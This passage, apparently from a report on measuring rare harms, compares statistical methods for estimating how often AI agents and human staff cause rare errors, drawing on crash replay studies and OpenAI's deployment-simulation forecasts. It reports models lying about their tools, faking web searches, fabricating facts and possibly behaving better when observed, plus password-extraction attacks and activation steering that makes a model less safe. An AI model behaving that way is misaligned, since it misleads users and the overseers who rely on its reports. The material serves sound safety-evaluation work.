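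To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to predict the highest p among 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten.

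Even when the highest p is low, a harmful answer can be likely across many queries. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, there is a 99% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 queries.

All these forecasts assume that the later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when that assumption fails, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) did in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. In their experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. When they tested only the mildest kind of attempt and forecast the results for other kinds, the forecast's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

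A forecast can fail even without such a shift if the most dangerous queries are rare. In the main version of the password experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of queries. A test set of 44 queries has an 87% chance of containing none, while a later set of 891 will almost certainly contain some. The researchers created that gap deliberately, but they found the same bias with real prompts from chatbot users that had been marked as toxic. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word.

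Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its highest scores follow the line. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold and made leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The approach requires examples of the dangerous queries, so it can't protect against kinds of query nobody has thought of.

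OpenAI's method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) makes test queries more realistic by taking real conversations from a recent model and having the new model write the next reply. But as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out, the method gives less precise estimates when the behaviour is very rare. By the rule of three, 100,000 replayed conversations without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3 in 100,000, which could still mean almost 30,000 failures in a billion conversations.

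### Making rare events common on purpose

With importance sampling, researchers make dangerous situations much more common in a test than in reality, then weight the results to undo the exaggeration. Engineers can use it for accelerated testing of vehicles in a simulator. Let p(x) be how often situation x occurs in real traffic and q(x) how often it occurs in the test. After k runs, the estimated crash rate is

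rate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 for a run that ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 drivers who change lanes in front of another car leave a dangerously short gap, and a simulator raises that share to one half. Each run with a short gap then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If the automated car crashes in 50 of 500 such runs and in none of 500 ordinary ones, the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one crash per 100,000 lane changes. Without raising the share, the simulator would need about 5 million lane changes to produce 50 crashes.

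The stress-test example uses this formula, r = q × c. The conflict is a short gap, which arises in 1 of 10,000 lane changes, and the car crashes in 10% of those cases. A stress test can therefore give a rate for ordinary use if we know how often the situation arises. Naturalistic recordings of traffic can provide that frequency. If short gaps actually occur in 1 of 2,000 lane changes, the estimated crash rate is five times too low, and more simulated runs won't correct it.

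The method can also miss dangers that the designers didn't exaggerate. The 500 ordinary lane changes without a crash show only that the crash rate in those conditions is below 0.6%, which is 600 times the final estimate. If fog causes crashes at ordinary gaps, for example, the simulator might never reveal it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem for language models. If the altered sampling rarely produces some of the failures that matter, the few it does produce get very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable.

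In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a model answers a given harmful request. They altered the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sampled answers from the altered version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would usually include no harmful ones.

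Even a small probability of a harmful answer matters when many people make requests. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

The weights can be calculated here because a language model assigns a probability to every answer it could give, but it doesn't provide the probability that a user will make a particular request. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is of little use for predicting the risk across a million users.

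Open-ended office work makes this problem worse. An agent's situation includes the request, the contents of the folders, earlier messages and the replies of other software, and nobody has a model of how often each combination occurs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* defines an explicit reference distribution of prompts. This makes the probability well defined, but only for that distribution, not for any particular office. Importance sampling looks more practical for a narrow hazard that the office can count, such as fraudulent emails that ask for a change of bank details. The office can get the frequency of these emails from its mail server and measure the agent's failure rate in an isolated copy of the system.

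### What each method assumes

| Method | Main assumptions | What an office would need |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Events are independent, and the rate stays the same after the trial | A log of about 30,000 varied tasks for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
| Comparison of two rates | Also that agent and staff do similar tasks | Several hundred thousand tasks on each side |
| Extreme value theory | Serious events continue the same curve as near misses | A continuous measure of how close each task came to harm |
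| Forecast from query scores | The tail is straight on the chosen scale, and the test includes the riskiest kinds of query | Repeated runs of the same tasks, and tasks like those to come |
| Importance sampling | The real frequency of each situation is known, and the test covers every important way to fail | Counts of how often each hazard arises |

Every method in the table also assumes that the office notices all the events it is counting and raises no false alarms.

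## What if the detector errs more often than the event occurs?

Nobody can read a million sessions to find a hundred wrong deletions, so a company usually has to use a software detector, which may be a simple rule or a language model that reads each session's log. The company then counts the sessions the detector flags. The detector's sensitivity is the share of real events that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-events that it leaves unflagged. When events are rare, even a detector with excellent specificity can flag far more non-events than real events.

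### One real event in twelve flags

Suppose a wrong deletion happens in 1 of 10,000 sessions, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million sessions, it produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deletion | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No wrong deletion | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 1 flag in 12 is real. A company that simply counts flags will report 10.9 wrong deletions per 10,000 sessions, about 11 times the true rate. In general,

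raw rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Here real events contribute 0.9 per 10,000 to the raw rate and false alarms contribute 10. If the agent caused twice as many real events, the raw rate would rise only from 10.9 to 11.8.

The detector still classifies 99.9% of the sessions correctly, though one that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% correctly. Researchers therefore often report stricter measures of agreement, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are real with the share of real events flagged. This detector would have a low F1 score, but *Not in My Backyard* (2025) warns that a model can score well on such measures and still tend to overcount or undercount a category.

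Pinterest faces this problem when it estimates, every day, what share of views go to content that breaks a given policy, using a language model to label a sample. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of views break the policy and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. Missing a tenth of the violations would lower the measured rate by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts mainly to avoid false alarms, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum.

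### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate. But the company has to know the detector's error rates, and small mistakes in the specificity make the result badly wrong.

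| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.90% (correct) | 1.0 |
| 80% | 99.90% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 99.91% | 2.1 |
| 90% | 99.95% | 6.6 |
| 90% | 99.89% | −0.1 |

An error of a hundredth of a percentage point in the specificity doubles the estimate or makes it negative, while an error of ten points in the sensitivity hardly matters. If the company tests the detector on 10,000 sessions known to be harmless, the detector will flag about 10 of them, and the 95% interval for that count is 4.8 to 18.4. The corrected rate could then range from −8.3 to 6.8 per 10,000. To estimate the rate to within 50% of its true value, the company would need about 1.9 million known harmless sessions.

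Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a medical example. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test was negative for 31 of 32 people without HIV and positive for 208 of 221 people with it. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The corrected estimate would be 5.7% if there had been no false positives among those 32 people, and about −1% if there had been two.

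An honest interval has to include this uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues give the variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where p is the raw rate in n records, π is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, estimated from m known events and r known non-events. In the HIV example, the 32 people without HIV account for about 80% of the variance. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object that the correction treats a test's accuracy as known. That is a fair complaint about how people often use it, but Rogan and Gladen's original paper already had the extra terms.

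Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the filing example, the false-alarm rate is more than nine tenths of the measured rate, so the correction is badly needed but very unreliable.

### When the detector treats people and agents differently

If the detector made the same mistakes on both groups, a comparison could survive some error. But engineers usually tune a detector on the logs they have, which are mostly the agent's. They remove the false alarms they find there, and may never see how a clerk moves a file back and forth or clears out old drafts before lunch. Suppose both groups delete the wrong file in 1 of 10,000 sessions:

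| | Agent | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 99.97% | 99.89% |
| Real events flagged per 10,000 sessions | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| False alarms per 10,000 sessions | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| Raw rate per 10,000 sessions | 3.9 | 11.7 |

The staff appear three times as bad as the agent, although the true rates are equal. Correcting both raw rates with the detector's error rates for the agent widens the gap, giving 1.0 for the agent and 9.7 for the staff. Edwards and colleagues advise estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for each group unless there is reason to think they are the same.

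Unequal sensitivity can also hide a real gap, as can incomplete records of the staff's mistakes. Reviewing every flag removes the false alarms but not this problem, because reviewers never see the events the detector missed.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar failure when language models graded other models' answers. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but the two graders' raw verdicts put Gemma about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 22 or 33 points, depending on the grader, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. The graders could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did considerably better with Qwen's. With separate error rates for each model, Gemma was no longer significantly behind,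 but the intervals were too wide to be useful, and one ran from −64 to +53 points.

These were two language models answering the same questions. A clerk's log and an agent's log probably differ more, so applying the same correction to both seems even riskier.

Fiedler recommends calculating sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each group and checking that the two values are high and similar. That check isn't enough for rare events. If the detector had 90% sensitivity for the staff as well as the agent, the two values would be almost identical (0.8997 for the agent and 0.8989 for the staff), but the raw rates would differ threefold. For rare events, the company should compare the false-alarm rates directly with the event rate.

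### Reviewing flags and a sample of the rest

The company can avoid estimating specificity by having people review every flag. In the first example, they would review 1,090 sessions and find the 90 real events among them. The 10 missed events are harder to find because they are spread over 998,910 unflagged sessions. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions would almost certainly contain none of the missed events, and by the rule of three, finding none would show only that the detector had missed no more than about 1,000.

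Stratified sampling uses the reviewers' time better if the detector gives each session a score. Reviewers look at a larger share of the suspicious sessions, and each event they find counts for as many sessions as the reviewed one represents. With invented results:

| Sessions | Number | Reviewed | Weight | Events found | Estimated events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
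| Just below the threshold | 8,910 | 2,970 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Low score | 990,000 | 990 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 99 events. If reviewers had found a single wrong deletion among the low-scoring sessions, the estimate would have been 1,099. The zero in the last row is therefore only limited reassurance, but leaving those sessions out would be worse. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a correction that stays valid no matter how biased the model's labels are, as long as every record has a known chance of human review that isn't close to zero.

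Pinterest samples in much the same way, choosing content by its views multiplied by a risk score. This put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as choosing by views alone. In a simulation, using the risk score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the original score, because a few records then had very large weights.

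Driving researchers also accept many false alarms, and rely on people to remove them by watching the video. *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms* (Sudweeks, 2015) reports that the 100-Car Study's software produced more than 120,000 triggers, of which about 11,500 were valid. The trigger for sudden steering gave 51 false alarms for each valid one, and a single vehicle produced about 65,000 of them, probably because of faulty equipment. But without that trigger, the researchers would have missed 17% of the events they found. Sudweeks trained a classifier that removed 42% of the trigger's false alarms, but it also discarded 19% of the near-crashes.

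SHRP 2 had other ways of finding events that its triggers missed. According to Hankey and colleagues, drivers could report a crash or press a button, staff looked for new damage on the cars, and analysts sometimes came across an event while watching video for another purpose. An office could collect complaints about lost files and check how many of the sessions behind them its detector had flagged. If it had flagged 18 of 20, its sensitivity would be roughly 90%, though probably less for losses that nobody complains about.

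### Human reviewers also miss rare events

Reviewers get worse at spotting events as the events become rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or harmless. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1% of those images on average. Taking a majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate further, because voting amplifies errors that most people make.

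About 8% of the flags in the filing example are real, close to the 10% in that experiment. If the company's reviewers did as badly, they would confirm only about 44 of the 90 real events. They may do better, since wrong deletions may be easier to recognise than cancerous cells and the students weren't specialists. The company can measure how many wrong deletions its reviewers miss by slipping known ones into the queue.

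Epping and colleagues also tested remedies on a commercial labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Workers missed fewer cancerous images when half, rather than 20%, of the practice images with feedback were cancerous, and when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no. Adjusting the combined probabilities afterwards helped further. SHRP 2 also guarded against fatigue, with a ten-minute break every hour and a four-hour daily limit for new analysts. At least two people checked every crash and near-crash.

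When comparing agents with staff, reviewers shouldn't know whose session they are reading, since they may judge the same deletion more harshly if they think a machine did it. The company can mix both groups' sessions in one queue, remove names and put the logs in a common format. It may also have to remove exact times, because fifty actions in a minute would reveal an agent. Asking reviewers to guess who did each task would show whether these steps work. Reviewers also shouldn't see the detector's verdict before reaching their own, because they may simply agree with it.

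### Language models as graders

A language model may grade real records about as well as a trained person. Dobi and colleagues tested Pinterest's model on items that policy experts had labelled. Its accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers', and its F1 score was within about 0.5%. This is good evidence for content like Pinterest's, though the company ran the test itself and doesn't publish how common most violations are. Sensitivity also varied between models by ten percentage points or more, so switching graders could look like a change in users' behaviour. Pinterest still sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, partly to catch such changes.

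In the agent cohort study described earlier, a human reviewer agreed with the automatic coding in all 50 tasks checked. By the rule of three, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 6%. An error rate that high would matter little for a behaviour seen in 18% of tasks, but a great deal for one seen in 0.01%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include uncertainty about a grader's accuracy in the final interval. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar. In the researchers' check, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers repeated the Rogan–Gladen calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random sample of papers and new values for sensitivity and specificity, and reported the middle 95% of the results.

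This procedure would fail if the grader had made no false alarms on the 94 dissimilar pairs, because every repetition would then use a false-alarm rate of zero. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, avoid this problem by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count. They also recommend dividing the human labels unevenly between events and non-events. Their variance formula gives a split of about 1,000 known harmless sessions to every known wrong deletion in the filing example.

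Prediction-powered inference combines a small, randomly chosen set of human labels with the grader's labels for the whole log, without estimating sensitivity or specificity:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in the log − flag rate in the sample)

The basic version sets λ to 1, and a tuned version chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the basic version is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. The advantage is small when events are rare. The table applies the variance formulas to the filing example, where the true rate is 1 per 10,000, the log has a million sessions and people label another 100,000 chosen at random.

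| Method | Sessions people review | Standard error per 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 100,000 | 1.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic | 100,000 | 1.1 |
| Human labels alone | 100,000 | 0.32 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 100,000 | 0.31 |
| Review of every flag in the log | 1,090 | 0.09, but leaves out missed events |

The detector's false alarms add so much noise that two of the methods do worse than ignoring the detector. The tuned version does slightly better only because it gives the flags a weight of less than a tenth. Using the detector to choose which sessions people review helps far more than using it to adjust the final figure.

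Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it still works if the event rate in the labelled sample differs from the rate in the log. For example, if the company used labels from last year, when wrong deletions were five times as common, basic prediction-powered inference would give 1.4 per 10,000 instead of 1.0. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 1.0, provided the detector's sensitivity and specificity hadn't changed. Fiedler's biology graders didn't have the same sensitivity and specificity for two language models, so a company comparing an agent with its staff needs newly labelled sessions from both.

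## Can humans and agents be put through the same recorded situations?

If the agent and the staff faced different situations, comparing them is unfair even with perfect labels, and standardisation corrects only for differences that someone recorded. Replay can avoid this problem by holding a recorded situation fixed and changing who acts in it. Road researchers call this counterfactual simulation, because it estimates what would have happened with a different driver.

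### Replaying fatal crashes

Early on, Waymo used replay to simulate each test driver's takeover as if the driver had left the car alone. This shows what the car would have done, which a count of disengagements can't. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports 47 contacts in 6.1 million miles of driving in 2019, including 29 that happened only in the simulation.

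In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022, formally published in April 2026), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues replayed fatal crashes with Waymo's software in place of road users who had been involved. They started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who would use the results. The researchers then excluded heavy vehicles, fast roads and places that had changed since the crash. This left 72 crashes, in which Waymo's software could take the place of 91 road users.

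In 52 of these cases, the software replaced the initiator, the driver whose surprising action had started the conflict, for example by running a red light. It avoided every crash because it didn't repeat that action. In the other 39, it replaced the responder, who had to react to someone else.

| Outcome with Waymo's software as the responder | Cases |
|---|---|
| No crash, and no urgent braking or steering | 20 |
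| No crash, after urgent braking or steering | 12 |
| Crash despite urgent braking or steering | 4 |
| Another vehicle hit the car from behind | 3 |

Many of the original drivers were drunk, and some may have been distracted, so outperforming them is a low standard. Scanlon and colleagues therefore added a second comparison for the 16 cases that required urgent action, using a model of a sober driver who always watches the conflict.

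### The attentive-driver model

The model needs a response time, but no single value fits every situation. In experiments where the car ahead brakes, average response times range from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) report in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* that the time gap between the two cars explains 88% of this variation. It is also unclear when to start measuring, because a driver approaching a red light already expects the car ahead to brake, while a driver on an open motorway does not.

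Engström and colleagues therefore start the clock at the first surprising evidence. For a car braking ahead, they stop it when the car's image grows by 0.05 radians per second, by which time the gap is clearly closing. They call the interval the ramp-up time and fit a straight line:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

If a were 0.4 seconds and b were 0.7 (both made-up values), a driver would respond after 0.75 seconds to evidence that took half a second to build up, and after 1.8 seconds to evidence that took two seconds to build up.

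The data came from SHRP 2, which had 119 suitable rear-end crashes and 3,669 near-crashes. Two annotators marked the times in a random selection of these events, using the forward video and a trace of how fast the car ahead grew in the image. They discussed any disagreement of 0.3 seconds or more. The analysis covers only 36 events because marking them took so much labour. Waymo later used more data to extend the method to other kinds of conflict, and also based the model's braking and swerving on human crashes and near-crashes.

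In the 16 Chandler conflicts, the modelled driver avoided 10 crashes and Waymo's software avoided 12. Waymo's software cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the modelled driver. A difference of two crashes could easily be due to chance. The six conflicts in which the modelled driver crashed are stronger evidence, because Waymo's software had the lower injury risk in all of them. But all six involved someone turning left across the car's path, so they may all reflect the same advantage.

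Waymo also decides how strict the test is. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the company chooses the intercept, a in the formula above. At 40 mph, lowering the intercept by 0.2 seconds gives the modelled driver an extra 3.6 metres to brake.

### A human who drives at Waymo's speed

Scanlon and colleagues write that their attentive driver doesn't exist in the human population, since real people sometimes look away. The model is a demanding standard in that respect, but it takes over only once a conflict has begun. Until then it drives exactly as Waymo's software does, so the study can't show whether an attentive person would have approached more cautiously. In one case, the model's injury risk was higher than the original driver's, because that driver was going slightly below the speed limit and Waymo's software drove at the limit.

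In January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old who was crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The child had come out from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, according to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). Waymo used its own model to estimate that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph (IBTimes UK, *Waymo Admits One of Their Robotaxi's Hit a Child in California*).

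With the braking values from the Chandler study, braking a quarter of a second earlier would reduce the impact speed from 14 to 6 mph, so the claim depends heavily on the model's response time. It depends even more on the approach speed. Suppose the modelled driver responds after one second. At 17 mph, the car travels 7.6 metres before braking and another 2.1 metres while slowing to 14 mph, so the child was 9.7 metres away when the response time began. At 14 mph, the driver would travel 6.3 metres before braking and 3.2 metres while braking, stopping after 9.5 metres, just short of the child. Assuming a response time of 0.7 or 1.5 seconds changes the highest approach speed at which the driver could stop in time by less than 1 mph.

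NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation and noted that it was drop-off time at a nearby school, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles around. A careful driver might well have slowed by 3 mph there, but a model that is given Waymo's speed can't account for that.

Researchers can also put real people into a fixed conflict. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, used a driving simulator to study which evasive manoeuvres people choose. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, then compared a newer model with people's behaviour in nearly identical scenarios. They adjusted its parameters by hand for two kinds of conflict and found that it also matched people closely in a third, without further adjustment. Such checks are necessary because a model that reacts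 more slowly than people would make a car compared with it look better than it should. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of such models, describes an earlier one that braked later than real drivers did in near-crashes.

### When the other road users can't react

In a replay, the recorded road users repeat what they did, even if the new driver does something else. If the simulated car stops where the original one drove on, the recorded car behind may drive straight through it. Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025), in *Fractional Collisions*, a study from the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, replace the recorded reaction with many possible human ones:

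expected collisions = Σ p(t) × C(t)

p(t) is the probability that a person responds after time t, and C(t) is 1 if that response is too late and 0 if it isn't. The full version also varies how hard people brake. In one example, where a car cuts in, 56% of modelled drivers avoid a crash, so the scene counts as 0.44 of a collision.

The researchers tested the method on 82 reconstructed SHRP 2 scenes, 17 of which had ended in a collision. Its total of 17.15 predicted collisions was close only because two errors cancelled out. It predicted 12.6 collisions in the 17 crash scenes and 4.56 in the 65 others. The researchers had also chosen a sample with a much higher share of crashes than the database, where they found 33 collisions and 497 near-collisions of the relevant kinds. If the sampled scenes were typical, the method would predict about 59 collisions there rather than the actual 33. On dashcam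 videos from the company Nexar, most of which showed crashes, it predicted 79 collisions where 131 had happened.

Roy-Singh and colleagues then replaced the human responder with Nuro's software in 205 scenes. The software had 26 collisions, compared with 103 for the original drivers and the 68 that modelled typical drivers would have had. Many scenes were in the set because the original driver had failed, so replacing those drivers with typical ones removes a third of the crashes. Nuro's advantage is therefore closer to a factor of 2.6 than 4. Testing an office agent only on replays of clerks' worst mistakes would exaggerate its advantage in the same way.

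### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI uses replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after its release. The procedure in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* begins with a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI removes identifying information, keeps each conversation up to the sampled message and discards the rest. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a language model with fixed instructions grades each reply for the known kinds. The share it flags is the forecast. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model. (This tests whether the replay predicts what the graders will flag, even if the graders are wrong.)

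The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026, and 20 categories of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The forecasts for the earlier models are retrospective. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

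| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best success was its forecast for lying about tools, because the rate tripled and the replay predicted it. Among types of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, got 7 right. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, but the replay got all four right.

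OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. This is more informative than the correlation between predicted and actual rates, which was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over all 60 forecasts for three releases. The correlation makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others with every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with actual rates, calculated from the published figures, is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

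The forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the old rates would continue (p = 0.66). They were more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change that much, so they can't tell when to trust the replay over the old rate. The test result also depends heavily on single categories. The p-value was 0.20 before the researchers corrected a copying error in the old rate for fabricated facts.

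The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 21 times too low, while an estimate that assumed the old rate would have been only about three times too low. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. Most of the large errors remained, so they came from differences between the test software and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

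Models also rarely take a replay for a test. Asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from standard evaluations. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being observed should therefore be less likely to change its behaviour in a replay than in a standard evaluation.

### Files, websites and accounts that have changed

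A chat reply depends mostly on the conversation, which OpenAI has on record. An agent's next step also depends on files, websites and accounts, which have usually changed since the original run. If an agent deleted a folder, a new agent can't face the same decision later unless someone kept a copy. Running an untested agent on the live system instead could cause the damage the replay is supposed to predict.

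OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools, writing the response when the agent runs a command. OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used Codex, its programming agent. The simulator was given the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to online services.

To test the realism, another model was given a real and a simulated continuation of a session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, where guessing would give 50%. However, the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4 and may miss the same flaws. A plausible response can also be wrong. For example, if the simulator invents a backup folder, the agent may delete a file it would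 otherwise have kept. Stronger evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, which gave misbehaviour rates roughly within the margin of error of the real ones.

The researchers could use only sessions for which they had the complete code. An office would need equally complete copies of its shared folders and mailboxes, taken before each task.

### Public conversations in place of private logs

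Outsiders can't see OpenAI's logs, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Yu and colleagues used to estimate how common harmful requests are. The average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with recent private data. Using WildChat, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

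That is useful for a free dataset from 2023 and 2024, but Sheahan and Carroll (2026) show its limits in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* In their slightly larger set of models, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. For the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. A few very large errors probably account for most of that figure, since the average error for all misalignment categories was a factor of 3.6. Even so, public chats look like a poor basis for judging office agents.

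Outside auditors usually can't read a model's reasoning. When the reasoning was withheld from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

### What a human replay would need

All these forecasts compare a new model with an earlier one. They can show that GPT-5.4 lies about its tools more often than GPT-5.2 did, but not whether it lies about them more often than human assistants exaggerate how thoroughly they checked something. No person has answered the same messages and had their answers scored by the same graders.

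For a human version, the filing office would first have to record situations as they were before anyone acted, including the request, the folders, earlier messages and permissions. It should sample them from all tasks, not just those that went wrong. Each clerk and the agent would then do the task in a separate, isolated copy of the recorded situation.

The clerks must not know how the original task ended, because someone who knows that a file disappeared will look for it. For the same reason, nobody should replay a task they remember. But the clerks should know the office's folders as well as the original clerk did, and have the same time and interruptions. Otherwise the replay becomes an ordinary test with more realistic material. The same graders should judge the clerks' and the agents' work without knowing who did it.

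The point at which clerks and the agent take over also affects the comparison. If the recording starts in the middle of an agent's session, the clerk inherits the agent's plan and any problems it has created, just as the attentive driver inherits Waymo's speed. Starting at the original request avoids this. Starting later is useful for studying one decision, such as whether to confirm a deletion, but the office should then take starting points from both clerks' and agents' work.

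The office can check the replay as OpenAI did, by having clerks replay tasks that clerks originally did. If they delete the wrong file in 2 of 10,000 replayed tasks but in 7.5 of 10,000 real ones, they are probably being more careful because they know it is a replay. The agent's result would need the same check.

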